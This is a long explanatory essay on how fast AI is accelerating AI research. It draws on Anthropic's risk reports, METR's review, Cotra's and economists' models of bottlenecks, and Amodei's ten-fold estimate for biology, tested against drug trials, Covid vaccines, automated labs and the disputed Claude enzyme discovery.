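### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and increased its monitoring of its own AI development.

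In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than two-fold. METR also read the private version. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

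In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

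Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In early November it wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expects from its next models. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

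### From a doubled pace to a ten-fold uplift

A doubled overall pace implies that AI multiplies researchers' work by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated this multiplier in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Researchers improve only the software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, faster software progress has to supply the whole acceleration. If software and hardware each used to add one unit of progress a year, and hardware still adds one, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. If software used to supply two thirds of progress,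 it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. She estimates that software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates researchers from experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, and combines them with a Cobb–Douglas formula (an elasticity of substitution of one). Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase between four-fold and nine-fold to make software improve two to three times as fast.

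The third step accounts for diminishing returns, which set in sooner when progress is faster. In the past, Anthropic offset them by hiring people and buying more computers. Its human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so the contribution from AI has to keep rising to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the uplift needed today may be about ten-fold, though she calls this figure very uncertain.

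She notes that ten-fold agrees surprisingly well with the staff's own estimate of 12-fold. The agreement is encouraging, but METR discounts the staff poll, and the calculation behind the ten-fold figure could easily have produced five or twenty. Greenblatt's rough formula, for instance, gave an uplift of only about 3.5 for a doubled pace. It converts labour directly into overall progress, with no separate allowance for progress from larger training runs.

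Because of the parallel penalty, Cotra thinks that Anthropic probably could not have reached the same speed by hiring any number of people.

### What ten-fold, hundred-fold and thousand-fold would take

By the same method, larger speedups would be much harder to reach. If software supplied half of earlier progress and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, the overall speedup is the average of one and the software speedup. A tenfold overall speedup then requires software to improve 19 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 19 squared, or 361. Only the first row of the table is Cotra's own estimate, at the top of her range. The other rows extrapolate from her assumptions and do not account for diminishing returns.

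| Overall speedup of AI progress | Speedup of software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 19 | 361 |
| 100 | 199 | about 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | about 4 million |

With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, the last three uplifts fall to about 210, 15,000 and one million, still far larger than the ten-fold uplift that Anthropic may have today.

A very large AI workforce would not necessarily speed up progress ten-fold. Millions of AI researchers at a company with thousands of employees would be about a thousand per employee. With a parallel penalty exponent of 0.5, this is an uplift of about 32, which in Cotra's model speeds up software about 5.6-fold and overall progress about 3.3-fold. With the milder exponent of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the overall speedup is about seven-fold. The chips running these AI researchers would also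 be unavailable for their experiments. To reach ten-fold in this model, the AI researchers would have to think faster than people, choose better experiments or help speed up hardware growth too.

The Cobb–Douglas assumption matters even more when the labour uplift is this large. If Anthropic's uplift is 12 and the elasticity of substitution is one, as Cotra assumes, software improves about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast. If the elasticity is two thirds, overall progress is about 1.7 times as fast. Both results fall well within METR's range, so we can't tell from its measurement which is right. With an elasticity of two thirds, software progress could never exceed four times its old speed, and overall progress could never exceed 2.5 times, however much labour AI added, whereas with an elasticity of one there is no limit. A company that has doubled its pace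 may therefore have little room left to accelerate, or it may go on to become many times faster.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's main objection concerns what the benchmarks measure. METR, the AI Futures Project and others often measure AI ability by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. On METR's chart, the length of task that models complete with 80% success rises from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. As a rule of thumb, that length has doubled with each five-point gain on the Epoch index. If the rule held for AECI at 29 points a year, the length would double about every two months.

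Data from inside the companies look very different. In September OpenAI published its AI systems' monthly success rates from January to July on real research tasks of different lengths, and in November it released an update with a longer series and a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for its Gemini Argon model, covering a single period. Naam finds that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures of the tools that AI uses.

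The task lengths Naam derives from index scores are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. METR had expected some gap, because its task lengths assume a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Even a ten-fold difference in speed would still leave a three- or four-fold gap. A constant gap would matter little if task lengths keep doubling every few months, since even a hundred-fold difference is only about seven doublings. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict.

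Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, because a computer can grade them. Research problems are often vague, and part of the work is deciding what to try. METR agrees that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Rodriguez notes that benchmarks can also understate improvement, since AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster even as AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

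Naam's data are consistent with METR's doubling. A researcher who checks on an AI every 15 minutes can still work much faster than one without it, and METR found that most of the gain comes from this kind of assistance. His figures are stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do the research alone, because an AI that fails one in five 16-minute tasks needs someone to catch its mistakes.

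He also criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI and Google. He calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects to double its pace of progress, and wants AI companies to compete over how much they disclose.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has limited confidence in this because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. It thinks the acceleration may itself be increasing and cannot rule out much faster progress within six months. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would predict superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead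 the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Self-reports are consistent with this estimate. Anthropic's figures for the uplift in staff productivity rose from four-fold with Mythos to about six-fold with Mythos 5 and then to 12-fold. In Cotra's model, these uplifts would give overall speedups of about 1.5, 1.7 and 2.2 times. But all three figures are the kind of self-report that METR does not trust.

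Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong, and he now thinks superintelligence is much more likely within one to two years. The doubling also came a few months earlier than in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, which put it in early 2027.

Three successive rounds of improvement do not show that the process can sustain itself. In July METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to continue by itself. That depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research.

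Cotra's assumptions make this condition easy to work out. Suppose, as Chan and colleagues do, that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort needed for the next. If compute for experiments stays fixed and effort depends on the square root of labour, then labour has to quadruple each time software efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the other doubling has to come from each AI researcher becoming better or faster. If efficient software also halves the compute each experiment needs, so that researchers can run twice as many, then doubling the number of AI researchers is just enough to keep the pace steady, provided that they do not duplicate one another's work.

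Small differences in these assumptions determine whether Anthropic's acceleration grows or fades. METR looked for evidence in the company's records of software efficiency, experiments and data, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

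## Economic models in which the slowest tasks keep the speedup below ten-fold

Economists were studying such bottlenecks long before AI companies began to measure their own speed. Some of their models imply that even a ten-fold speedup of research is too much to expect, without assuming that AI will disappoint. Charles Jones of Stanford, who has done much to develop them, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

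### Weak links

In a 2019 book chapter, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled the production of goods and ideas as tasks that machines take over one after another. When the tasks are poor substitutes for each other, automating most of them brings only a limited gain, because the remaining tasks hold back output. Economists call these slow, essential tasks weak links. Growth could still become explosive, but only if AI took over every task.

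In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at only 0.3. Using evidence from American industry since 1950, they find that if firms had kept improving their machines but had never given them new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

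### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a field of research consists of ten essential tasks, each taking a tenth of its resources, and AI makes nine of them a thousand times faster. With an elasticity of 0.3, research output is

[0.1 × (x₁^(−7/3) + x₂^(−7/3) + … + x₁₀^(−7/3))]^(−3/7)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts of each task that researchers get done, compared with before. At the start every x is 1 and so is the output. Because the exponent is negative, a task that becomes abundant almost drops out of the sum. Each of the nine fast tasks now adds a hundred-millionth, while the tenth still adds a tenth. Output rises to 2.7 times its old level, and making the nine tasks a million times faster would hardly change that.

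The bottleneck rule gave a speedup of 9.9 for what looks like the same case, even with no substitution. It assumes that researchers can start the next slow step as soon as they finish the rest of the work, so they get through almost ten times as many slow steps a year. Jones and Tonetti's calculation keeps the amount of the tenth task fixed. This is the situation at an observatory whose telescope already works every clear night, where astronomers who analyse their data faster do not get more nights. Most fields fall somewhere in the wide gap between these two cases.

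| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup if the tenth task stays at its old volume | Speedup if everyone can move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 61 |

The right-hand column assumes that ten times as many people do ten times as much of the tenth task. If they get in each other's way, with a parallel penalty exponent of 0.5, they do only about 3.2 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.3, the speedup then stays below 8.5-fold no matter how fast AI does the other nine tasks. The tenth task would also take up most of the budget, because even without a parallel penalty its share of all research effort would rise from 10% to about 93%.

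Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that AI has to take over the vast majority of weak links before the gains become large. He writes that computers can do the calculations, but people still have to decide "what hypothesis to test". If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and no extra people work on the remaining tasks, AI would have to take over about 99.5% of research to speed it up ten-fold. If researchers could move freely to the remaining tasks, 80% would be enough.

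These thresholds offer a rough check on the ten-fold labour uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic. With an elasticity of 0.3, a ten-fold uplift would require AI to have cut the time needed for at least four fifths of the researchers' work to almost nothing. Claude led only 26% of the work in August, though it collaborated on more than 90%. So either the joint work is already extremely fast, research tasks substitute for one another more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume, or the uplift is less than ten-fold.

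Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when AI gradually takes over tasks in research and in the rest of the economy. If automation continues at its historical pace and people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, ideas in their model eventually accumulate about 6.7 times as fast as in 2020. The speedup takes a very long time, with growth of income per person rising only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have, progress accelerates without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

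### Where the weak links are

The share of research that AI cannot speed up differs by field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a model for comparing fields, from cancer drugs to software, in which the speedup depends on how many of a field's tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, finds that the main difference between fields is in testing. Drug and chip designers have to make and test physical objects, while programmers can go through almost every stage on a computer, thousands of times if necessary. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that AI's help is uneven within fields too. Tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, help a great deal with design, while other tools help less with finding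 good questions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make real-world testing central to their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that advances in AI methods, the building of useful products and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers have to try a system on a small scale, learn from its failures and widen its use step by step, as the makers of self-driving cars have done. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades as well.

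Agglomerations' *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that ideas will still face barriers to implementation even if AI supplies millions of new researchers. Slow adoption of ideas does not lower the speedup of intellectual progress, but testing does, because a drug that nobody has tried on patients is only a candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest in medicine and engineering and weakest in mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

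*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) weighs the arguments for and against AI speeding up economic growth about ten-fold. The case in favour rests largely on companies being able to copy AI workers. In standard models, researchers produce ideas, ideas make the economy more productive, and a richer economy can afford more research. This loop is weakened because the human population does not grow in step with income. An AI workforce could, and progress would then lead to faster progress.

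They considered objections including regulation, shortages of physical inputs and slow automation. They judged that most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of explosive growth. Their argument depends on AI being able to replace people across almost all kinds of work. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks will limit progress however many AI workers companies copy.

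### What forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes the pilot survey in which the estimated probability of a three-fold speedup of AI progress rose to 18%. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight specialists in AI forecasting, five of whom had a relevant higher degree or research experience, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

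METR measured progress by effective compute. To meet its criterion, effective compute had to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years before 2024. No single benchmark can compare models that differ so much in capability, so an imaginary panel of experts would judge when two models were equally useful.

The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate, and that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones.

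| Condition | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | more likely than not | some much more sceptical |

Better scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks hardly changed the forecasters' minds, since many of them already expected AI to master it by 2027. The last row is the most relevant to weak links. A forecaster who doubts that progress would triple even after AI had replaced the researchers presumably thinks that something else holds progress back, or does not trust the panel.

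The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of Covid. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the specialists' was above 18%. The gap did not close even when they assumed a ten-fold acceleration of AI.

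METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small, answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants may have understood the terms differently. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about the start of 2027, so some forecasters may have given low estimates because they expected the acceleration later, not because they thought weak links would prevent it. The participants also answered more than a year before METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

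### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182, and the 25 were those who agreed. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

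Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but in 16 interviews researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some regarded computing power as an engineering problem that money would solve, and others saw physical limits. One researcher at an AI company said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

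Fifteen separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having ideas harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty was judging ideas, because AI can easily produce many. If they are right, judgement limits the overall speedup, and making everything else faster only lengthens the queue of ideas waiting to be assessed. A doctoral student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while AI models tend to learn what is typical.

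Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched earlier objections fail firsthand, but they also work for firms that need to impress investors. The sample was not random, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort some of the answers. The interviews are a good record of reasons for optimism and doubt, but they include no estimate of how much faster research would go.

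### How quickly people's share of the work shrinks

Weak links limit the speedup only until they are automated, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes once the last one is. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion from a model in which AI learns new tasks from data. If the tasks are connected, so that data from some helps to automate others, AI eventually takes over every task, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Growth can explode even when tasks are very poor substitutes, partly because data does not wear out. The model also allows a long, uneven period in which AI quickly takes over a cluster of related tasks while people still do most other work.

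Researchers can also replace a slow step instead of automating it. Jones and Tonetti describe each task, such as tilling the soil, as something people have always done but find new ways to do, from hand tools to the ox and plough to the tractor. AlphaFold gave biologists a new way to find protein structures, which they previously had to work out by experiment. A new method may remove a weak link that looked permanent. But a researcher who has the structure in seconds still has to find out whether a drug that fits it helps patients, so the delay may only move to a later step.

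Tadepalli calculates how fast AI research must be automated to keep its slowest tasks from holding back progress. He estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete half the time, automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. With an elasticity of 0.3, one doubling raises the maximum output of people working with unlimited AI workers about 3.7-fold, and two doublings raise it about 13-fold.

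In his central estimate, which uses an elasticity of 0.61, this ceiling doubles 3.45 times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. For progress to accelerate, it has to double more than once each time research effort doubles, which it did in 85% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Software also has to become efficient enough for the same chips to run a growing AI workforce, and both conditions held in only 49% of simulations. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model with a similar result, in which progress can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

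Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of their disagreement to weak links. How fast people's share of tasks shrinks may matter more than the elasticity. The table treats each rate as constant.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Time for that share to fall by nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, American business as a whole | 1.7% | about 135 years |
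| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 4% | about 58 years |
| Tadepalli, AI research, from better software alone | 69% | about 2 years |
| Tadepalli, AI research, with growing computing power | 92% | about 11 months |

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the rates rise over time but start far lower. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of Charles Jones's reasoning sensible and objects chiefly that automation will come sooner than he is willing to imagine. The economists' case for a speedup below ten-fold requires research tasks to be poor substitutes for one another and some of them to resist automation for decades. Their critics' case depends on the recent trend in AI's abilities extending to every essential task, including those that people find hardest to define.

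There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Tadepalli counts a task as automated when its length falls within the horizon that METR measures, but Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that in real research AI is reliable only on much shorter tasks. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, which may be the most important weak link in AI research. His rate comes from software and research tasks done at a computer, so it doesn't show how soon AI could take over animal studies, factory trials or other work that must be done by hand.

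## Dario Amodei's estimate of about ten-fold for biology and medicine

Dario Amodei, who did research in biology and neuroscience before he ran an AI company, thinks AI could speed up biology about ten-fold, even though people do much of the work by hand, on cells, animals and patients that change at their own pace. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He calls the figure a guess.

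Amodei's estimate applies from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he kept the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks of AI. Because the estimate only applies once such a model exists, results from 2025 and 2026 can test his assumptions but not the ten-fold figure itself.

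### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei similarly asks how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task needs, and he lists five limits on how much intelligence can help.

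The speed of the outside world limits research, because cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A lack of data can also limit it. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex for anyone to predict far ahead. If errors in a chaotic system double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend accurate forecasts by only about ten days. Laws, habits and governments add further constraints, and Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. He treats only physical limits, such as the speed of light, as absolute.

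He expects the others to loosen with time. For example, AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment, or help redesign clinical trials. Progress would then be tightly limited at first and speed up as AI found ways around the obstacles.

Amodei uses the list to reject two extreme views. He argues that AI can't transform the world in days, because somebody has to build hardware and run experiments. He finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster. The economist Tyler Cowen is closer to the sceptical end. His reply in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives more weight to human imperfections and to institutional and legal constraints.

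Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has people or robots carry them out, and invents new ways of measuring. This is his answer to the many biologists who doubt that AI can help much because they see it as a tool that can analyse data but not produce better data.

### Why ten-fold and not a hundred-fold

Amodei estimates that biology gains about one major tool or insight a year, such as gene editing, genome sequencing or mRNA vaccines, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. If they account for half of progress and the rest of biology kept its old pace, the whole field would move only about 5.5 times as fast. So his ten-fold estimate also depends on most other advances following from these discoveries, as he believes they do.

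He gives several reasons for thinking that talent limits these discoveries. The same few people often make them, frequently in small projects that nobody thought promising, and many could have come years earlier. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a feature of bacteria that researchers had known about for some 25 years before anyone put it to use. But part of that delay was due to missing data. Researchers noticed the repeating DNA in 1987 but did not match the stretches between the repeats to viruses until 2005, when laboratories had sequenced enough genomes. The seven years from that match to a programmable cutting tool in 2012 are a better guide than the full 25 to how much time faster thinking could have saved.

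Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and instruments would have to work first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as large a speedup. These views are compatible because his objection is about the time that successive experiments take. If a line of research needs five successive rounds of year-long experiments, nobody can finish it in less than five years, but a large enough workforce could pursue thousands of such lines at once.

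Some commenters on the forum LessWrong found the estimate in Amodei's essay too low. One saw no reason why AI should stay near the level of the best people for five to ten years. Another expected humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least ten-fold compared with human hands. Amodei had said in a footnote that AI would probably keep improving itself, but that other limits would make this matter less than people imagine. Robots would speed up experiments delayed by a lack of technicians more than those limited by how fast cells divide.

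### From drug target to approved medicine

Drug development shows how much time faster thinking could save. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly published these typical figures in 2010. The figures start once researchers have chosen a target, usually a protein in the body that a drug might act on.

| Stage | Typical length | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | 80% |
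| Turn it into a promising lead | 1.5 years | 75% |
| Refine the lead | 2 years | 85% |
| Test it in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase II: first evidence that it works in patients | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase III: large trial to confirm the benefit | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |
| **Whole path** | **13.5 years** | **about 4%** |

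If AI made all thinking instant, and the first three stages were nothing but thinking, those 4.5 years would disappear and nine would remain. By the bottleneck rule, a drug would then reach patients only 1.5 times as fast. The assumption about the first three stages is generous, since chemists have to make and test the molecules.

Better thinking could also raise the success rate, which would help more. About 12% of the drugs that enter Phase I become medicines. If all of them did, the same number of Phase I trials would produce about 8.5 times as many new medicines a year. Hospitals would have to run more than five times as many Phase III trials, because only 18% of the drugs now reach Phase III. The first of the new medicines would still arrive nine years after AI designed them, so Amodei's five to ten years would allow barely one round of trials.

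Amodei's estimate therefore depends on the trials themselves shrinking. He assumes about a year per drug from start to finish, with many drugs in parallel and a few attempts at each. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months, and researchers need a huge trial to measure so small a benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is in fact inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients.

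Safety tests don't shrink in the same way. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case, however well the drug works. It also takes longer to show that a drug works against a slow disease. Amodei accepts that this is a particular problem for ageing, which happens over decades.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines show

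Amodei's best evidence for faster trials is the Covid-19 vaccines. He writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Moderna's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States nine months after the first trial injection and about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

| Step in 2020 | Dates | Days |
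|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Make and check the first batch, get permission to test it | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Application and review | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took only two of the 342 days, because scientists had already spent years on mRNA and on related coronaviruses. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The AI could have helped more by doing the earlier research sooner.

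Some of the other delays were physical. Volunteers in the large trial received two doses four weeks apart, and Moderna counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, so no result was possible in the first six weeks. The company then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus, and its first result was based on 95 infections among 30,000 volunteers. More volunteers would have shortened that wait, so its length depended partly on money and organisation.

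Governments and companies had already cut most of the procedural delays. The US government paid manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies prepared each trial while the previous one was running, and the US regulator took less than three weeks to review Moderna's application. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more, so these changes made this one about ten times faster. The wide spread of the virus also helped, since a trial for a rarer disease would have waited far longer for 95 infections.

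Finishing in two months would have been much harder, because the US regulator wanted a median of two months' safety data after the second dose. Even if every volunteer had received the first dose on day one, the large trial would have lasted three months. With nine weeks for the first batch and six for a short early trial, the total would have been just over six months, so a project without any gaps would have been less than twice as fast as the real one. Going faster would have required regulators to accept less safety evidence.

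### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has so far helped more with the early stages of drug development than the late ones. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in a 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today* that 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI had passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. Only four of ten had passed Phase II, which is about normal. Ten is a small sample, but there is a plausible reason for the pattern. Phase I largely tests whether the body tolerates a molecule, and chemists can design for that. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and researchers may not yet understand the disease well enough to predict that.

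The strongest result of 2025 came from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to pick the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for animal safety tests, compared with 4.5 years in the table above. If the later stages took their usual time, that would shorten the whole process from 13.5 years to 10.5, a speedup of about 1.3-fold.

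Recursion, another company that relies on AI, gave up its most advanced drug, for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, in May 2025. Early scans of patients had looked promising, but longer treatment did not confirm the benefit.

### Automated laboratories

Biologists spend much of their time waiting, even before a drug reaches patients. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to Amodei, the biology writer Niko McCarty calls the speed of experiments probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Almost every experiment in molecular biology begins with copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. The laboratory bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best. A salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes could make the steps that involve growing bacteria about twice as fast, but human cells divide only about once a day.

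Robots can run many more experiments at once, but they can't change those rates. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. With people still handling the chemicals, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. It did this in only six rounds, each building on the one before, and the first three took two months. This is the pattern Amodei describes, in which much of the work runs in parallel but each round includes a delay that nobody can remove.

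McCarty doubts that laboratories will automate most experiments soon, because even common ones often fail to give the same result twice and somebody has to find out why. He quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

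### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026. In September, its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the group's first result, a set of enzymes from viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for one of the enzymes.

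Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If that means two weeks to three months, the agents did it between 16 and 100 times faster. But the analysis was only the first step. Anthropic does not know what the enzymes do, and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results do not demonstrate gene editing. Laboratory work could settle the question, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's statement that human scientists perform all of its laboratory work.

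Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had also been sharing the unpublished research with Claude. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports both sides' statements.

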